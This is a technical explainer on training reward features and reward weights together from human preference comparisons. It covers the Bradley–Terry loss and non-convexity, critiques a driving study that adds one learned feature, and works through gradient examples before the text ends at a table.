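# Training reward features and reward weights together from preference comparisons

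## Preference comparisons, features and the loss

A reward model is a function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options people prefer. An option may be a stretch of driving by a simulated car or an answer from a chatbot. A second system, such as a robot's planner or a language model in training, then searches for options with a high reward. Preference-based reward learning fits the reward model to comparisons. A person repeatedly picks between two options, and an algorithm adjusts the model until it gives the chosen options higher numbers than the rejected ones.

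Many reward models have two parts. A neural network turns each option into a list of numbers, the reward features, and a vector of reward weights combines them into a single reward by a weighted sum. Joint training fits both parts to the same comparisons in the same run. Designers then don't have to write the features by hand, but fitting is harder because the right value for a weight depends on what its feature currently computes, and vice versa.

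### Why comparisons, and what one records

Comparisons are easier for people to give than demonstrations or numerical scores. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people often cannot demonstrate the trajectory they want (the sequence of states a system passes through), for instance with a many-jointed robot arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and that they also struggle to score one numerically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments as evidence that relative judgements take less effort and vary less, partly because people don't have to remember an absolute scale, which drifts in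 memory.

The evidence is less settled on whether comparisons also make better training data than scores. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge that had access to the true reward and so could give exact scores. On simulated robot tasks, models trained on comparisons still did much better than models trained on the scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

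For each comparison, Christiano and colleagues stored two short clips and a label. The label put all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person judged them equally good. If the person could not compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair. The record did not include how much better the preferred clip was, or why the person preferred it.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving simulation in which a red car moves from the right lane into the middle one, and a person chooses between two trajectories for a nearby blue car. Suppose the blue car slows down and leaves a gap in one trajectory, but keeps its speed and passes close in the other. Someone who picks the first may care about clearance, or may simply like slow driving. The same ambiguity arises when a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine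 out of a wool jumper, and one answer lists the steps while the other lists the same steps, warns that hot water shrinks wool, and is twice as long. Someone who picks the second may value the warning, or may simply prefer a longer answer.

### From features to probability to loss

Write x for an option and φ_θ(x) for its reward features, the numbers that a network with parameters θ computes from it. The reward weights w form a vector of the same length, and the reward is

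r(x) = w·φ_θ(x).

A chatbot answer usually gets one feature vector for the whole text. For a trajectory, the network computes features at each time step and the model adds them up: φ_θ(x) = Σ_t φ_θ(x_t), where x_t is the state at step t. As Christiano and colleagues noted, this plain sum assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

For a recorded pair, the feature difference Δφ is the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. The margin m = w·Δφ is then the difference in reward, positive when the model ranks the pair as the person did. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the margin into the probability of the choice that the person made:

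P = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at m = 0. The margin is therefore the log odds of the choice, log(P / (1 − P)). In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The cross-entropy preference loss is the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

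−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Minimising the loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the language-model version, warns that the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different problem. With the logarithm taken first, a confident error adds a lot to the loss, which rises roughly in proportion to the size of a wrong margin but approaches zero as a correct margin grows.

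Let z be 1 if the person chose option A and 0 if they chose B, and let P_A be the model's probability for A. The loss for the pair is −[z log P_A + (1 − z) log(1 − P_A)]. Katz and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign on the first term, so minimising their version would push P_A towards zero whichever option the person chose. This is presumably a misprint, because their trained models do predict choices.

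This example uses made-up numbers for the driving pair. There are two features, speed and clearance, and three time steps. The blue car slows down in trajectory A and passes close in trajectory B. The person prefers A.

| Feature | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Speed, B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Clearance, A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
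| Clearance, B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The feature difference is Δφ = (1.3 − 2.5, 2.4 − 1.5) = (−1.2, 0.9). With weights w = (1, 2), trajectory A has a reward of 1.3 + 4.8 = 6.1 and B has a reward of 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5, so the margin is 0.6. The model gives the person's choice, A, a probability of σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, and the loss is about 0.44. If the person had picked B, the margin would have been −0.6 and the loss about 1.04. A model that gives every option the same reward has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

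Training can lower the loss from 0.44 in two ways. It can raise the weight on clearance from 2 to 3, which makes the margin −1.2 + 2.7 = 1.5 and lowers the loss to about 0.20. Or it can leave the weights alone and change the network until the difference in clearance grows from 0.9 to 1.35. Both changes produce the same margin and loss, so this one comparison is no reason to prefer either.

### Convex with frozen features, not with learned ones

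Suppose first that the features are frozen and only the weights are trained. Then Δφ is a fixed list of numbers for each pair, and fitting the weights is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs are the feature differences, and there is no intercept because a constant added to both rewards cancels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this reduction to work by Springall in 1973.

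The logistic regression loss is convex in w. The matrix of second derivatives of a pair's loss is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) Δφ Δφᵀ, so the curvature along any direction v is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) (v·Δφ)², which is never negative. An average of such losses is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the infimum of the loss from any starting point, but convexity does not guarantee that only one w reaches it, or that any finite w does.

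Once θ is trained too, the margin contains a product of two unknowns, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex. The smallest example has one feature, φ_θ(x) = θx, one weight w, and one pair whose inputs differ by 1, so that m = wθ. The loss is log(1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.018 at both w = θ = 2 and w = θ = −2, but 0.69 at their midpoint, w = θ = 0. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends. The slope at this midpoint is also zero in both directions, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. Real networks are also nonlinear in θ, unlike the single multiplication in this example.

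Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss comes to predict the true choice probabilities as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough. They call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum, so their theorem instead assumes that the remaining gap in the loss is small. It does not establish how small the gap is in an actual run. They also take the embeddings that feed the network as given.

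### From hand-coded features to language models

Robotics research began with the convex version. Sadigh and colleagues learned weights for driving from comparisons, using a reward linear in features that people had designed. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) lists seven such features for driving, including a term that falls off exponentially with distance from the lane centre, the car's alignment with the road, the distance to other cars and a penalty for reversing. This line of work mostly kept a probability distribution over w and updated it after each answer, instead of running gradient descent, but it used the same logistic choice probability as above. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an account by the Stanford robotics lab ILIAD of its follow-up work, notes in a footnote that neural network embeddings could serve as the features, and it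 closes by naming learned features as a way to handle complex tasks.

Christiano and colleagues had by then dropped hand-coded features. For Atari games, their reward network passed four stacked video frames through four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then output one number. They wrote the reward as a single function, without mentioning features or weights. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, does the same and treats the fitting as binary classification with the cross-entropy loss. But a network with this final layer still computes a weighted sum of its last 64 activations, plus a constant that cancels between clips of equal length. The activations are the features φ_θ, and the last layer's weights are w.

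Language-model reward models have the same structure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took a model already trained to write summaries and added a randomly initialised linear head that outputs one number. They then trained it to predict which of two summaries a person had judged better. The InstructGPT project, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and had the model output a scalar reward instead. Lambert describes the linear head as still the most common design in 2026. Its input is typically the hidden state at the last token of the answer, a vector with thousands of unlabelled entries.

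| Work | Option x | Features φ_θ(x) | What the comparisons train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | driving trajectory | hand-written formulas, summed over time | w only |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | clip of 25 time steps | 64 activations, summed over time | θ and w |
| Stiennon and colleagues | post and summary | final hidden state of a language model | θ and w |

Christiano and colleagues, however, trained their reward networks from scratch, while a reward model built from a language model starts with features that already encode much about text, and only its head is randomly initialized.

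### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about people

Sun and colleagues spell out assumptions that most earlier work left implicit. They assume that every option has one fixed true reward, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each option's reward and picks the option with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution for every pair. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives the older Thurstone model.

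Under these assumptions, the chance of an unexpected choice depends only on the reward difference. It follows that log odds add across comparisons, which can be tested. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 in both comparisons, so the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1, meaning 90% prefer A to C.

People sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that the error rate does not fall to zero as the reward difference grows, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes the predicted probability from σ(m) to 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, where m is the margin, or predicted reward difference. The change matters most for confident predictions. If the margin is 5 and the person chooses the wrong option, the plain loss is about 5.0, while the corrected loss is about 2.9 and hardly grows at larger margins. Without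 the correction, a few mistaken answers can reduce large margins.

Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. Two long technical answers may differ in quality as much as two short ones, yet get near-random votes because few readers can follow them. The model can only fit such votes with a small reward difference, so the size of a reward difference reflects both how much better one option is and how easily people can tell.

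The assumption of a single reward is the more serious one. Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over label quality, yet their labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Close calls and carelessness may account for most of the disagreement, but some of it could be real difference in taste, and the Bradley–Terry model treats all of it as noise. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, a mild preference that nobody in the population holds. The model also cannot represent a cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because the three margins must sum to zero. With one vote per pair, the best fit gives all three options the same reward. Better features do not help, because w·φ_θ(x) is still one number per option.

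Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best answer needs only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves. The exact shape of the noise is therefore less worrying. The argument helps little when the population is divided or preferences form a cycle, because there is no single order to recover.

Bad labels do more harm when features and weights are trained together. With frozen features and only a few weights, one bad label usually has little effect because all the other pairs constrain the same weights. A large network can change its features to fit individual comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model overfit after a single pass when all comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, and attributes this to the strong correlation among comparisons from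 the same labelling task. According to Lambert, language-model reward models are now usually trained for at most one pass over the data.

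## A complete procedure: one learned feature for driving

Katz and colleagues trained features and weights together for one driver at a time, from only 70 comparisons per driver. They kept four hand-coded features and added a single learned one, rather than letting a network compute the whole reward, so that people could still interpret the result.

Earlier results had made Katz and colleagues doubt that hand-coded features were enough. Sadigh and colleagues had fitted driving rewards to different people's answers and got similar rewards for all of them. Stanford ILIAD found much the same with ten people, although one preferred collisions to leaving the road and another regarded some collisions as near misses. Drivers may agree this closely, but Katz and colleagues suspected that the features were too coarse. A model with four features can express only a few differences in taste, so people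 with different driving styles could end up with similar weights.

### Four features written by hand

The simulator describes each car by its position u across the road, its position y along the road, its heading ψ and its speed v. The robot drives the blue car, and the red car makes the same lane change in every scene. At each time step, four formulas turn these values into features.

| Feature | Formula at one time step | Where it is highest |
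|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp(−c²), where c is the distance to the nearest lane centre | in the middle of a lane |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² | at maximum speed, v = 1 |
| Heading | sin ψ | pointing straight down the road, ψ = 90° |
| Collision avoidance | −exp(−(7Δu² + 3Δy²)), where Δu and Δy are the gaps between the cars | far from the red car |

Katz and colleagues wrote the formulas so that higher values are better, and they allowed only non-negative weights, which leaves fewer weight vectors to search. They print the lane formula without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since that version would reward a car for leaving its lane. The formula is probably missing a scale factor too. Lane centres are 0.17 apart, so even with the minus sign the feature drops only from 1 at the centre of a lane to 0.993 on the line between two lanes.

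A weight changes how much a feature counts, but not the feature's shape. The heading feature is 1 for a car that points straight ahead, 0 for one that points sideways and −1 for one that points backwards. Compared with pointing straight ahead, pointing sideways therefore lowers the reward by exactly half as much as pointing backwards, whatever the weight, so the model does not fit a driver who finds both equally unacceptable.

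### Estimating the weights from chosen queries

The first phase estimates the weights without a network. Katz and colleagues start with a uniform distribution over the possible weights and update it after every answer with Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the weights that predicted the answer better. In the driving example above, the feature differences were −1.2 for speed and 0.9 for clearance. Suppose only the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) are possible, each with probability 0.5. Weights of (1, 2) give the person's choice a probability of σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, and weights of (2, 1) give it σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18. After this answer, the probability of (1, 2) is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.18) ≈ 0.78.

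Real weights vary continuously, and their distribution has no simple formula. The researchers therefore represent it by samples drawn with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights.

In active querying, an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs that would rule out as much as possible of the remaining distribution. Later researchers got better results by maximising information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. But Katz and colleagues give an example of a pair with high information gain where the person must choose between the blue car repeatedly crashing into the red car and the blue car leaving the road and reversing. The answer would show which of these the person minds more, but little about how they like to drive.

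They instead adopted a method that Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, had used for aircraft encounters over cities. From the sampled weights, it picks the two vectors w_i and w_j that maximise

p(w_i) p(w_j) + μ‖w_i − w_j‖.

The product is large for weights that fit the answers so far, the distance is large for weights that disagree enough for a person to notice, and μ sets the balance between the two. An optimiser then searches for the best trajectory under each of the two weight vectors, so both trajectories are good driving by some standard. The driver compares them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* used a similar idea earlier, with a pool of 7,000 queries built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 environments.

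The balance between the two terms may shift during a session. Katz and colleagues compute p without normalising it, so it shrinks with every answer. If a weight vector typically gives each of the driver's choices a probability of 0.8, its score after 70 answers is 0.8⁷⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the product of two such scores is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Unless μ shrinks as well, the choice then depends almost entirely on the distance. This has a limited effect because every candidate is sampled from the current distribution and therefore already fits the answers fairly well.

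### Adding a learned feature

After the queries, a fifth term joins the sum:

r = w_hc·φ_hc + w_nn φ_nn.

Here φ_hc holds the four hand-coded features, φ_nn is the one number the network computes, and w_hc and w_nn are their weights. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had already replaced the plain weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can fit curved relationships between features and reward. But people still had to design the features.

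The network's four inputs are the blue car's position across the road u, its heading ψ, its speed v and its distance d from the red car. Katz and colleagues left out the position along the road because it is irrelevant on its own. The inputs feed 100 ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A final unit combines the 100 outputs and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The hand-coded features, averaged over a trajectory, stay within the same range, so no feature dominates just because its numbers are larger.

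The network is small, but it has 601 weights and offsets, with 4 × 100 + 100 in the hidden layer and 101 in the final unit. The training data for each driver consist of 70 either-or answers. The network can probably memorise them, so low training loss would be poor evidence that it had learned anything real about the driver's preferences.

Training uses the cross-entropy preference loss. The printed formula has a wrong sign, which also appears in the copy of the paper on a University of Southern California website, so it is not a typesetting error confined to one version. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loss for robot-arm tasks with both terms correctly negative.

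### The training loop

The second phase runs offline, on answers that the driver has already given:

1. Set the four hand-coded weights to their estimates from the first phase. Draw w_nn and the network's parameters at random.
2. In every epoch (one pass over the training pairs), update the network's parameters with NADAM, a form of gradient descent with momentum and adaptive step sizes, at a learning rate of 0.001.
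3. In every 20th epoch, also update the reward weights by gradient descent.
4. Do this 40 times, resetting the weights each time.
5. Keep the five networks that predict the validation answers best.

Katz and colleagues update the weights because the first phase fitted the weights on the hand-coded features to a model with only four features, and those values may stop being optimal once the fifth feature changes. For example, if the network starts to compute something that also rises when the car points straight ahead, the model counts heading twice, and the weight on the hand-coded heading feature should fall.

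They update the weights infrequently because the first phase has already produced decent estimates, and they found that doing so improved learning. But the first phase estimates only the weights on the four hand-coded features. The weight on the learned feature starts at a random value, and they don't describe a separate schedule for it. They report no results for other schedules, such as updating everything at every step, so it is unclear how much the 20-epoch interval matters. They also don't give the step size for the weights or the number of epochs.

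The loss is not convex in the features and weights together, so different random starts can lead to different models, and it makes sense to run the training many times. But 30 validation answers are few for choosing among 40 runs. Each answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and for a model that is right 80% of the time, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 7 points.

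The validation answers may also not be fully independent of the training. In the instructions for sisl's *FeatureLearningPrefs*, the code that accompanies the paper, training starts from the last weights of the 100-query session. These weights would already reflect the 30 answers later used for validation. The test answers come from a separate session, so they do not have this problem.

### Predicting the test answers

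Fifteen people with driving licences took part. Each answered 100 queries that the active method chose for them, the first 70 for training and the other 30 for validation. All fifteen then answered the same 75 test queries. The researchers made these test queries by drawing random pairs of hand-coded weight vectors and computing a locally optimal trajectory for each vector.

The baseline was the method from earlier work, which used only the four hand-coded features. Adding the learned feature raised test accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was user 3, for whom the hand-coded features had already given the highest accuracy of any driver. In general, the gains were larger for drivers whose baseline accuracy was lower.

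Fifteen drivers is a small sample, but the direction of the result is hard to attribute to chance. If each driver's accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of 14 or more rises out of 15 would be about 0.0005. This calculation treats the drivers as independent, which is somewhat generous because they all judged the same 75 pairs. The individual gains are less certain. If the 2% is in percentage points, it amounts to 1.5 answers out of 75. The paper's error bars show only how much the five selected networks differ from one another and leave out the uncertainty from having 75 test answers.

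It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the learned feature. The mixed model's weights on the hand-coded features were trained further on the cross-entropy loss, and its best runs were selected by validation accuracy, while the baseline keeps its weights from the Bayesian phase. A fairer control would refit only the weights on the four hand-coded features, using the same loss and the same 70 answers. Katz and colleagues report no such control, although it would take little compute, because with frozen features it is a logistic regression with four unknowns.

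Gains were larger for drivers with poor baselines. Katz and colleagues take this as a sign that the hand-coded features could not describe those drivers' preferences, but the same pattern would appear if the first phase had estimated their weights badly and the extra training had corrected them. The restriction to non-negative weights could also matter. User 13 often chose trajectories in which the car drove backwards, and no non-negative weight on sin ψ can represent that preference. The paper does not specify whether the gradient steps keep the restriction.

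Refitting alone probably would not produce gains as large as 21%. Both phases use the same logistic choice probability, so they should reach similar estimates when fitting four weights to 70 or more answers. Refitting could plausibly account for several of the smaller gains.

The choice of queries is another limitation, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The active method chose every training pair to narrow down the weights on the four hand-coded features, without considering where the learned feature would be uncertain. Both trajectories in each pair were also optimised for some mixture of the hand-coded features. Sadigh and colleagues had warned that a learned reward depends strongly on the trajectories in training. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) adds that choosing queries by uncertainty about parameters can be suboptimal, and here the uncertainty covered only four of the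 model's parameters.

This could make the learned feature look either worse or better than it is. If a driver cares about something the four formulas leave out, such as which side to overtake on, few training pairs may reveal it, and better queries might have produced larger gains. But the test pairs come from the same family of trajectories, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual trajectories that a planner might find when it maximises the new reward. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between feature learning and querying, so that the learned feature can inform later queries.

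### The trajectories that each reward favours

Katz and colleagues also examined what each driver's reward would make the car do, by finding the trajectory with the highest reward among 10,000. With hand-coded features only, this trajectory was the same for nearly every driver, as in the earlier studies. The exception was user 13, whose car began by moving backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied more from driver to driver.

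They read this variation as support for their hypothesis that the learned feature allows better personalisation. It is consistent with that hypothesis, but it could also arise by chance, because two networks that start from different random values and train on the same 70 answers may give the highest reward to different trajectories. The paper does not compare the best trajectories from the five networks kept for each driver, a comparison that would show how much variation arises in this way. The drivers also did not judge whether they preferred their own trajectory to someone else's.

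User 3's result is a reason to be cautious about relying on prediction accuracy. Katz and colleagues describe all the mixed model's trajectories except user 3's as safe, meaning that the car stayed on the road and avoided collisions. User 3's hand-coded model had been the most accurate of all. Choosing the best of 10,000 trajectories is more demanding than ranking a given pair, because a single badly overrated trajectory can be chosen over all the others. A small change in the reward can therefore leave most rankings unchanged and still change what the car does.

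### What the learned feature computed

The learned feature has four inputs, too many to plot at once, so Katz and colleagues plotted slices, varying one or two inputs and holding the rest fixed. They looked most closely at user 1. This driver's learned feature peaks sharply at a heading near 90°, which is straight down the road, and falls quickly to its minimum as the heading turns away. It has about the same value for sideways and backwards driving, which sin ψ cannot do. So part of what the network learned was a new function of heading, which already had a hand-coded feature.

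The same feature also responded to the other car. Its value dropped near the red car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the red car's left. Katz and colleagues interpret this as a preference for maintaining speed and keeping up with traffic. That is reasonable, but the plot only shows where the feature is high, and a preference for the left lane or for overtaking on the left could produce the same plot.

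The map was also symmetric, with the same value at a given distance ahead of the red car as at that distance behind it. The network could not have learned a difference, even from a driver who cared about it, because its input was the distance d, which is identical in the two cases. To check this, the researchers trained a network with a fifth input, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed, (y_blue − y_red) / (v_blue − v_red). When the blue car is faster, the sign of this ratio shows which car is ahead. The symmetry disappeared, and for user 1 the feature was higher in front of the red car than behind it, but the effect was not the same for every user. The ratio is also an awkward input, since it grows without limit as the two speeds become equal.

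Most of the learned features favoured driving straight and gave negative values to driving backwards, though how strongly they did so varied between drivers. For some drivers the feature also favoured turning right, but according to Katz and colleagues, the weight on the hand-coded heading feature was high enough in those cases to cancel this. Someone looking only at the learned feature would therefore think these drivers like to veer right, although the whole reward doesn't imply that.

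The hand-coded feature sin ψ may not fully offset the learned feature, because sin ψ is flat at 90° and the learned feature may still slope there. Suppose the heading weight is 1 and the learned term adds 0.1 for every radian the car turns to the right. The sum then peaks where cos ψ = 0.1, at about 84°, so the reward slightly favours a heading 6° to the right of straight ahead. The lane feature would have to stop the car from drifting.

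Katz and colleagues also tried more than one learned feature, but the additional ones were redundant and brought no significant improvement. This is unsurprising, since the loss never requires two features to differ. Because one feature had already combined heading, speed and collision avoidance, the researchers suggest that a reward with only learned features might also perform well, though it might need too much data to avoid overfitting.

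### A learned correction to a fixed reward

Cao and colleagues combine hand-coded and learned parts differently. They start with a fixed prior reward, which may be a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and add a correction that a network learns from comparisons. The network takes the prior reward as an input, along with the robot's state and action. As in the driving study, a final tanh limits the network's output to between −1 and 1, and the researchers rescale the prior to a similar size.

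In their experiments, a program with access to the true reward usually replaced the human judge. On two tasks, opening a door lock and pressing a button, robots trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while robots with the learned correction reached 100%. This comparison also lacks a control with refitted weights. But some of the priors contained only one feature, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object. A single feature leaves nothing to reweight, so the correction must have supplied information that the prior lacked. This is stronger evidence for a learned part than the driving study offers, although it used far more answers, with up to 5,000 comparisons allowed under the standard schedule.

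Keeping the prior fixed also avoids a problem with training one network in stages. Cao and colleagues took a reward network trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it on comparisons. On the button task, success stalled at 20%, which they attribute to the abrupt change of training objective. When they froze the same network and trained a separate correction on top, success reached 100%.

The robot still learned to succeed every time even when Cao and colleagues reversed the prior's sign, so that it rewarded the opposite of the task. They explain that the correction network learned to associate low values of the prior with preferred behaviour. In a smaller test, five volunteers replaced the program as judges and gave 400 answers in total on a window-opening task. The robot with a prior learned faster and succeeded more often than one whose reward network learned the whole reward from the comparisons.

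## How the gradients of features and weights depend on each other

Gradients are the lists of slopes that gradient descent follows downhill. The gradient for the weights contains the current features, and the gradient for the network contains the current weights. This mutual dependence led Katz and colleagues to keep adjusting the weights during training.

### Two gradients with a shared error factor

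Take a single pair in which the person preferred option A to option B. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to the margin m is

−(1 − σ(m)) = −s.

The error factor s is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ranking. It is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong, 0.5 when it is undecided, and close to 0 when it is confidently right. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for any parameter is −s times the derivative of the margin with respect to that parameter.

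The margin is w·Δφ, where Δφ = φ_θ(A) − φ_θ(B), so its derivative with respect to w is just Δφ. For the network, let J_A be the matrix of derivatives of A's features with respect to θ, with one row per feature and one column per network parameter, and let J_B be the same matrix for B. One network computes both sets of features, so a change in θ shifts both, and the margin responds only to the difference between the shifts. The two gradients are

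for w: −s·Δφ

for θ: −s·(J_A − J_B)ᵀw.

Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by ηs·Δφ and the network's parameters by ηs·(J_A − J_B)ᵀw. With many pairs, it averages their gradients before each step.

In the earlier driving example, the weights on speed and clearance were (1, 2), the feature difference was (−1.2, 0.9) and the margin was 0.6, so s ≈ 0.354. A step of size 1 changes the weights by about (−0.43, 0.32). The weight on speed falls because the preferred trajectory was slower, and the weight on clearance rises.

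Suppose a network computes both features. The derivative of the loss with respect to the feature difference is −s·w ≈ (−0.35, −0.71), so training pushes both entries of Δφ upwards, and pushes twice as hard on clearance because its weight is twice as large. For speed, this pushes the network to give the slower car a higher value, which makes the feature a worse measure of speed. The weight update corrects the same discrepancy by making speed count for less, while the feature update changes what the "speed" feature computes.

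The error factor is the same number in both gradients, and it doesn't show which part of the model caused the error. It also links the progress of the features and the weights, because it shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.047 at 3 and about 0.007 at 5. If the weights alone bring a pair to a margin of 3, the error factor in the network's gradient for that pair is less than a tenth of what it was at 0. In the driving study, the margin included the four hand-coded features, so the learned feature trained mainly on choices that those four did not already explain.

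The gradient for a whole dataset can be zero while the error factors remain large. In the earlier example of a population split 60 to 40 between A and B, each vote for A has an error factor of 0.4 at the best-fitting margin, and each vote for B has one of 0.6. The two groups' total contributions to the gradient therefore cancel.

### What the weights can learn from the features

Each step changes the weight vector w by a multiple of a feature difference, so after any number of steps, w is its starting value plus a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs. If a feature has the same value for both options in every pair, its weight never changes. If two features always differ by the same amount, their weights receive the same updates, even if people care about only one of them.

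The features also determine how an answer about one pair affects other options. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for frozen features. One update of the weights on the pair A, B changes the reward of some other option x by

ηs·φ(x)·Δφ.

The reward of x rises if its features align better with A's than with B's, whatever words x contains. For a second pair with feature difference Δφ′, the margin changes by ηs·Δφ′·Δφ. In the driving example with a step size of 0.1, the margin of a second pair with differences of (−0.5, 1.0) grows by 0.1 × 0.354 × 1.5 ≈ 0.05, although nobody has answered a question about that pair. The margin of a pair with differences of (0.9, 1.2) doesn't change, because that vector is perpendicular to Δφ.

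Razin and colleagues tested how far such generalisation reaches. Their prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed, then tested the trained reward models on paraphrases of these answers. Reward models with a linear head ranked all the original and paraphrased answers correctly. Implicit reward models, which compute the reward from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of an answer, fitted the original answers perfectly but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

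Agreement is an easy property for this purpose because pretrained language models already represent it. On ordinary chat data, the models with a linear head also lost some accuracy when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the answers. The formula for frozen features leaves out the terms that appear when the network trains too, and those terms depend on the architecture. However, the researchers trained every parameter in the experiments, and the results still matched what they expected from the formula.

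### Where the gradients vanish

The gradient for θ contains w as a factor. If all the weights are zero, the network receives no gradient from any pair, however badly the model ranks it, and does not train until the weights change. Each feature's weight multiplies that feature's row of J_A − J_B, so a feature with zero weight contributes nothing to the network's update, and training pushes a feature with a negative weight toward lower values for preferred options.

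Zero feature differences are less of an obstacle. The weights then receive no gradient, but the network still can, because features that are equal for two options may change differently as θ changes. For example, if the only feature is φ_θ(x) = θx and θ = 0, every option has a feature value of 0. A small increase in θ gives options with different x different feature values, so the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to θ if w is not zero.

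Learning stops completely if w is zero and Δφ is zero for every pair, as at w = θ = 0 in the earlier one-pair example with margin wθ. That point is a saddle, because the loss falls by about t²/2 if w and θ both move to t and rises by about the same amount if they move to t and −t. Small random starting values are therefore enough to escape the saddle, but progress is slow at first because the gradient near it is proportional to the distance from it.

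The loss also fails to be convex well away from this saddle. For the same two-parameter model, the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is

s²·(2mσ(m) − 1).

A negative determinant means that the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. The determinant is negative whenever the margin is below about 0.74. Training usually starts in this region, which includes every misranked pair and every correct ranking to which the model gives a probability below about 68%.

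Designers avoid the problem of zero weights by drawing them at random. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice of drawing each weight in a language-model reward model from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of features. With 2,000 features, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.02, but the weight vector has a length of about 1. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, likewise puts a random linear head on a language model and then trains both. Random weights let the network learn from the first step, although the weights it first trains against are arbitrary.

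In the driving study, the network trained against its random starting weight for longer because the weights changed only in every 20th epoch. If that weight was close to zero, the network's gradient was tiny until the first weight update. NADAM reduces this problem because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a gradient ten times smaller throughout does not produce steps ten times smaller.

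### One step in the smallest model

The interaction is easiest to follow in the earlier one-pair example. The network's only parameter is a, so the reward is w·a·x and the margin is w·a. Training starts at w = 0.1 and a = 1, with a step size of 1. The initial margin is 0.1 and the error factor is about 0.475.

The gradient for w is −s·a = −0.475, and the gradient for a is −s·w = −0.0475. The gradient for w is ten times as large because a is ten times as large as w.

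| What moves | w after the step | a after the step | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 0.1 | 1.0475 | 0.105 |
| Only w | 0.575 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Both | 0.575 | 1.0475 | 0.602 |

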